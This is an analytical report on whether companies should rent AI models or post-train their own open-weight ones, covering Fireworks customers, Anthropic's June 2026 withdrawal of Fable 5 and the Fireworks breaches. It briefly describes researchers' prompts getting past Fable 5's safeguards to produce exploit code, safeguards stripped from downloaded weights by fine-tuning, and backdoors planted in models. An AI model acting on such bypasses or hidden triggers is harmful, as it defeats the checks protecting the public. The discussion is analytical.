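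Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. It confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model. Moonshot said Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, uses the same base, but *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing power at 85 percent.

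Fireworks trained the open-weight model MiniMax M3 to plan, write and check slide decks for Genspark. The resulting model, Gen-1 Slides, matched Claude Opus 5 on 200 real tasks scored by Genspark's own graders. A thousand decks cost about $400 instead of $4,200, which is at the top of the range of savings Qiao gives. In live use, users rated 3.6 percent of its decks poorly, against 18 percent for the base model before this training. Genspark's slide product handles more than a trillion tokens a month, so the total saving can pay for far more training than $3,800 would. Genspark's research agent, which Fireworks trained from a Kimi model, saved less. Bordeaux reports 12 percent better quality at half the cost of closed models.

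Genspark still seems to rely on another company's model for much of its product. According to a customer story from Anthropic, Claude decides which of more than 150 tools Genspark's main agent should use next, and writes the code behind its documents and spreadsheets.

Qiao's healthcare examples are less clear. She said that Doximity, a professional network for American doctors, trained on Fireworks and topped a Stanford–Harvard safety benchmark. The benchmark, NOHARM, tests whether a system's advice could harm patients. Fortune (2026) reports that it used 1,100 real cases and about 13,000 annotations by physicians, and that Doximity's assistant, Ask, came first, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Doximity announced the result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026). But AMBOSS, a German competitor, claims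 first place for itself, ahead of Doximity, in *Independent benchmark* (2026). In a later financial statement, Doximity called Ask the top "U.S.-based model", which is consistent with AMBOSS's claim.

The ranking doesn't show how much training contributed, because Ask also searches a library of sources chosen by physicians and looks up drug doses with separate software. Mullie (2026) stresses in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* that Ask's reliability depends on the whole system and that a better model alone would not be enough.

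Qiao also said that a model trained by Heidi, which makes software for clinicians, was significantly better than the best closed model. Heidi's chief executive made a more modest claim the same week in *Fine-tuning a clinical AI model to frontier parity* (Kelly, 2026), which reports that clinicians who compared answers without knowing their source preferred Heidi's model 49.9 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rest. That is a tie, and Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model by then. Qiao may have meant another Heidi model, since the company has also trained some to summarise consultations. A tie is still useful to Heidi because its model is smaller and answers faster.

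Fireworks has also trained its own model. Kimi K3 is expensive to run because it reasons at such length, and *Introducing Ember-1* (Fireworks AI, 23 September 2026) describes a version of K3 that uses 40 percent fewer tokens. Developing it took more than 50 training experiments and 200 evaluations. Fireworks reports that reasoning was 35 to 50 percent shorter, with no loss of accuracy, across seven benchmarks and live traffic from two customers. On Bedside Bench, a set of 500 clinical cases from Doximity, it found that no other model it tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored higher for the same cost per task. Ember-1 is evidence that post-training can cut costs, but it doesn't support the case for ownership, since customers pay for access to a model that Fireworks trained.

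### How long a specialized lead lasts

Composer 2 shows why the base model only has to be good enough for Qiao's argument to hold. Its base, Kimi K2.5, scored 28 points below GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, and training closed about nine-tenths of that gap. But closed models also keep improving at specialized work, without training on the company's private data. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.4 and its successor scored 58.2, while GPT-5.2 scored 56.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. A specialized model that leads by a few points could therefore fall behind the next general release.

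Harvey moved away from an earlier fine-tuned model after general models outperformed it, according to Sacra's *Harvey workflow-first legal AI*. Practice Source's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* reports that the legal industry had also rejected such training because it expected better general models to make it pointless. Habib made the same objection to Qiao in 2024, using Bloomberg as his example.

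Harvey co-founder Gabe Pereyra explains in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that the company returned to training because better open-weight base models made post-training worthwhile for the first time. Sequoia's written guide to the event, also called *Own Your Intelligence*, describes the earlier situation as a "treadmill", in which a company might spend months on training only for the next frontier release to erase its gains. A better base makes each round of training more likely to reach the frontier, but new releases continue to advance it.

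The company's data and evaluation stay useful longer than the model's weights. Fireworks makes this point about Genspark, whose definition of a good slide deck can guide the training of whatever base model comes next. Cursor released Composer 2.5 about two months after Composer 2 and has since begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So a company that wants to stay ahead should expect to pay for training repeatedly. In the invented example, repeating the $600,000 project every year would add $50,000 a month to the cost of ownership. Even with a fivefold saving, the company would then need an API bill of more than $112,500 a month before training saved money.

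## The 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the response to Qiao's argument

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models for nearly three weeks because of a US government order. Two days after the order, Qiao used it as an example of what can happen to a company that rents its AI. Investors and other hosting companies soon made the same argument. In October hackers broke into Fireworks, which showed that a company training its own model can also depend heavily on a supplier.

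### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

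The developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. He received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, which was still available because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

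According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in playing down the report, but others can repeat the test on Kimi.

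Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

After Fable 5 came back, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it said "carries real costs for us with customers". These changes matter less than a shutdown, but they are closer to the complaints about closed APIs in Qiao's January op-ed.

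### Qiao's article on renting

Qiao published "Owning vs. Renting Intelligence" on X on 14 June. She begins, "Mythos got shut down this week", and calls the question of whether readers agreed with the decision "almost beside the point". Her concern was that a company that had built on intelligence it didn't control was suddenly exposed. The next day, elvis (2026), an AI engineer with a following on X, shared the article and credited Fireworks with making it much easier to own one's AI.

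She was right that a company running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines would not have been affected on 12 June. But a company that rents models can also protect itself by writing software that can switch between several vendors. Anthropic's customers could move to Opus 4.8 the same evening, with some loss of quality. Few can have depended on Fable 5, since it had been out for only three days. Losing a model after using it for a year and tuning hundreds of prompts to it would be much worse.

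Owning a model doesn't remove the political risk either. Sonya Huang of Sequoia described Jensen Huang's July campaign as an effort to ensure that open-weight models "remain available in the US", so some supporters evidently feared restrictions. The government could ban Fireworks from serving a Chinese model. A company with its own copy could still run it, but perhaps not legally.

### Supporters and their stakes

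At the event where Qiao gave her talk on training, Sonya Huang defined "sovereign AI" as companies owning their intelligence without external dependencies. She adapted the cryptocurrency slogan "not your keys, not your crypto" into "not your weights, not your product". According to Sequoia Capital's transcript, she named Alex Karp of Palantir and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as recent supporters of sovereign AI. Her reasons for owning a model were cost, speed, performance and independence from Anthropic and OpenAI, though she also praised both companies as partners.

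She compared owning a model to opening Pandora's box, because a company that used to just call an API now has to choose a base model, collect data, run training and monitor quality. In her view, a closed model gives a company "a higher floor, but a lower ceiling". Her warnings are more persuasive than her enthusiasm because Sequoia is an investor in Fireworks.

Fireworks announced its $1.505 billion funding round on 16 July, five weeks after the order. In Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026), Qiao describes two possible futures, one in which a few big laboratories own intelligence and everyone else rents it, and another in which every company builds its own. Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, one of the three firms that led the round, drew a less stark contrast, expecting companies to use frontier and open models together. Nvidia also took part, and AMD is another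 backer. Both sell the kind of chips companies need to train and run their own models.

Fireworks's competitors make the same pitch. Blackbird's *Baseten* (2026), an investor's announcement from 23 June, begins, "In AI, you can rent your intelligence or you can own it." Baseten, which also hosts open-weight models, had just raised $1.5 billion. Activant Capital, an investment firm, relays Baseten's report that customers leave closed APIs because of rate limits and prices, and because they can't own the weights or check how a model has changed. These complaints are believable, but Baseten hears them from people who have already chosen to leave.

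Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* adds that closed labs rent the same models to a company's competitors. But competitors can also download the same open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

### How much businesses use open-weight models

In July Fireworks reported annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, five times as much as a year earlier. Its daily volume grew from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion over the same period. Revenue per token therefore nearly doubled, which is a little surprising for a business that advertises low prices. The increase may have come from customers moving to larger models or buying more training.

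Fireworks says that 95 percent of these tokens come from specialized models. This is the best sign that Qiao's customers are following her advice, but a few very large customers could account for most of the volume. The figure doesn't show how many of the company's more than 10,000 customers have trained anything.

Fireworks's growth also doesn't measure open-weight models' overall share of business use. Bordeaux cites an October 2025 projection that spending on generative AI models would rise from $14 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2028. In July 2026, Fireworks's annualized revenue was about 7 percent of the 2025 total, and presumably a smaller share of the 2026 total. Open-weight models' share of spending must be larger than Fireworks's share, because many companies run these models on other hosts or their own machines. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, so their share of tokens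 should be higher than their share of spending.

Hebbia, which makes document-analysis software for financial firms, used Fireworks in a way that doesn't fit Qiao's account well. In *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia*, an undated interview by Asplund, a former Hebbia product manager said that the company used the service only for inference and wasn't interested in fine-tuning. He or she said that Hebbia's customers wanted to try DeepSeek because people were talking about it. Open models were "more of a novelty", and their traffic was tiny compared with the 50 to 100 billion tokens that Hebbia sent to other providers. The open models mentioned are DeepSeek and Llama, so the interview probably predates the much stronger open-weight models of 2026.

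Hebbia did value having a choice of models. Its software could send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Fireworks, and its sales staff told buyers they wouldn't be locked in to one developer. A company with that arrangement could have coped with the June shutdown without training a model.

### Renting the machines

A company that trains a model on Fireworks still rents the machines that run it. Because of this external dependency, the company isn't sovereign by Sonya Huang's definition. Fireworks replies that the customer can leave. Rob Ferguson, who works there, said in WorkOS's *The AI factory for open models* (2026) that customers can download the weights of the models they make.

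How much this is worth depends on how quickly a company can move. The former Hebbia manager said adding a new model from Fireworks took a couple of hours, but finding the same features elsewhere at a lower price would have been difficult. Hebbia was using standard models at low volume. A company with its own trillion-parameter model would also need another host with enough free GPUs. If it has never downloaded its weights, it may be unable to move when it most needs to.

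The manager also doubted that a service like Fireworks suits companies that train models. The manager argued that hosted inference "starts to lose out" once a company adapts a model to its field, because the company wants direct control of the hardware. Cursor and Harvey are counterexamples, since both trained their models with Fireworks, though Cursor has since begun training new ones on SpaceX's machines.

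### The break-ins at Fireworks

Companies that train models on Fireworks also give it some of the private data that Qiao considers their main advantage. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs, including keys to other services. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached models, datasets or inference traffic. Qiao wrote on X the next day that the company had contained the attack, and promised to make its security response the strongest in AI infrastructure, according to 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's fundraising.

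*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports a second intrusion two weeks later, on 24 October, when attackers reached Fireworks's development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. On 9 November Fireworks updated its notice to say that intruders had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese summary of the notice, describes the stolen datasets as fragments. It adds that Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves on some services, and that the company had found no evidence of leaked inference traffic.

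A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). Fireworks linked the attacks to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, so the thieves may not have cared about the training data, though someone else might.

David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traces what happened to three customers, while noting that their statements don't confirm a single intrusion behind all three:

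- **Uber:** The intruder used Fireworks's credentials to read drivers' licence data from cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. This happened on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before it told Uber.
- **Cursor:** A key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.
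- **Notion:** The exposed data included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, puts the number of affected workspaces below 1 percent and reports that most transcripts could not be tied to anyone.

By mid-November, Uber's notices to three states listed 7,870 people. In *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, Stan (2026) expected the total to rise and wrote that it was unclear why an inference provider had access to driver's licence data. One possible explanation is that the data was used for training, since Fireworks had named Uber in July as a company that trains and serves custom models on its platform.

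Closed developers can be hacked too, and their customers also send them private information. But a company that trains a model keeps its most useful examples in one place during training. If a thief copies the dataset and the weights, the company still owns its model but may no longer be the only one that has it. Training on its own machines would avoid the risk of a breach at the host, though many companies would protect those machines less well than a specialist does.

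Notion responded by disconnecting from Fireworks, deleting its data there and ending its use of the company to serve open-weight models. It was able to leave, but it had to disable Insights, a feature that relied on Fireworks to classify how customers used AI. Qiao had warned in June about this kind of exposure to a supplier, which in this case was Fireworks.

Fireworks still planned to raise money after the first break-in. Business Insider reported on 21 October that the company was in early talks at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, and Bloomberg reported talks in the same range on 10 November.

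### Trust in Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which deters some buyers. The former Hebbia manager said that customers who knew little about AI were "terrified" that their data would reach DeepSeek, even though Hebbia ran the model through Fireworks. In July 2026, the agenda for the podcast 20VC's interview with Qiao included whether to trust Chinese models with sensitive data.

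The question of where the data goes is the easiest to answer, because running a Chinese model on an American server doesn't send anything to the laboratory that trained it. Hebbia used this point to sell open models to its buyers. But an American host doesn't guarantee privacy, as Notion's and Uber's experience showed.

How the model behaves is harder to check. A developer can train a model to give slanted answers on political subjects or, in principle, to write insecure code in certain circumstances. Nobody can find these behaviours by reading the weights, and testers find only the ones they test for. Closed American models are just as opaque, but a buyer may trust the developer more or be able to sue it. Further training on a company's own data won't necessarily remove a hidden behaviour, because the training examples may never trigger it.

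Licences are a separate concern, because their terms apply wherever the model runs. The revenue clause in Kimi K3's licence affects Fireworks more than most of its customers, but a later model could have stricter terms. A company that already has K3 would normally keep the rights it was given, and would have to accept the new terms only if it upgraded.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic's control over its models made its customers vulnerable in June, but it also let the company respond to a safety problem. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people could have downloaded them for three days, and their copies would have kept working after the order.

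Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. A classifier runs alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. Refusals trained into the model take more work to remove, but the methods used to train a model on an insurer's format can also train it to stop refusing.

Qiao treated the merits of the decision as irrelevant and wrote as someone planning for an outage. That is reasonable advice for a business, but for safety the merits matter most, because the same power to withdraw a model can protect the public or disrupt customers for no good reason. Anthropic thought this order was a mistake but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

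The June withdrawal probably did little for safety. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, which nobody could withdraw. The case for keeping control of Mythos 5 is much stronger. Anthropic describes it as more effective at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity, keeping such a model closed gives defenders about that long to repair flaws before attackers can download something similar.

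That time is valuable for a model like Mythos 5 but matters very little for one that makes slides. Most models that Fireworks's customers train are closer to the slide-making model, so the objection applies mainly to the laboratories that release powerful base models. But the customers need those releases, and the better a base model suits their purposes, the more it matters that nobody can take it back.
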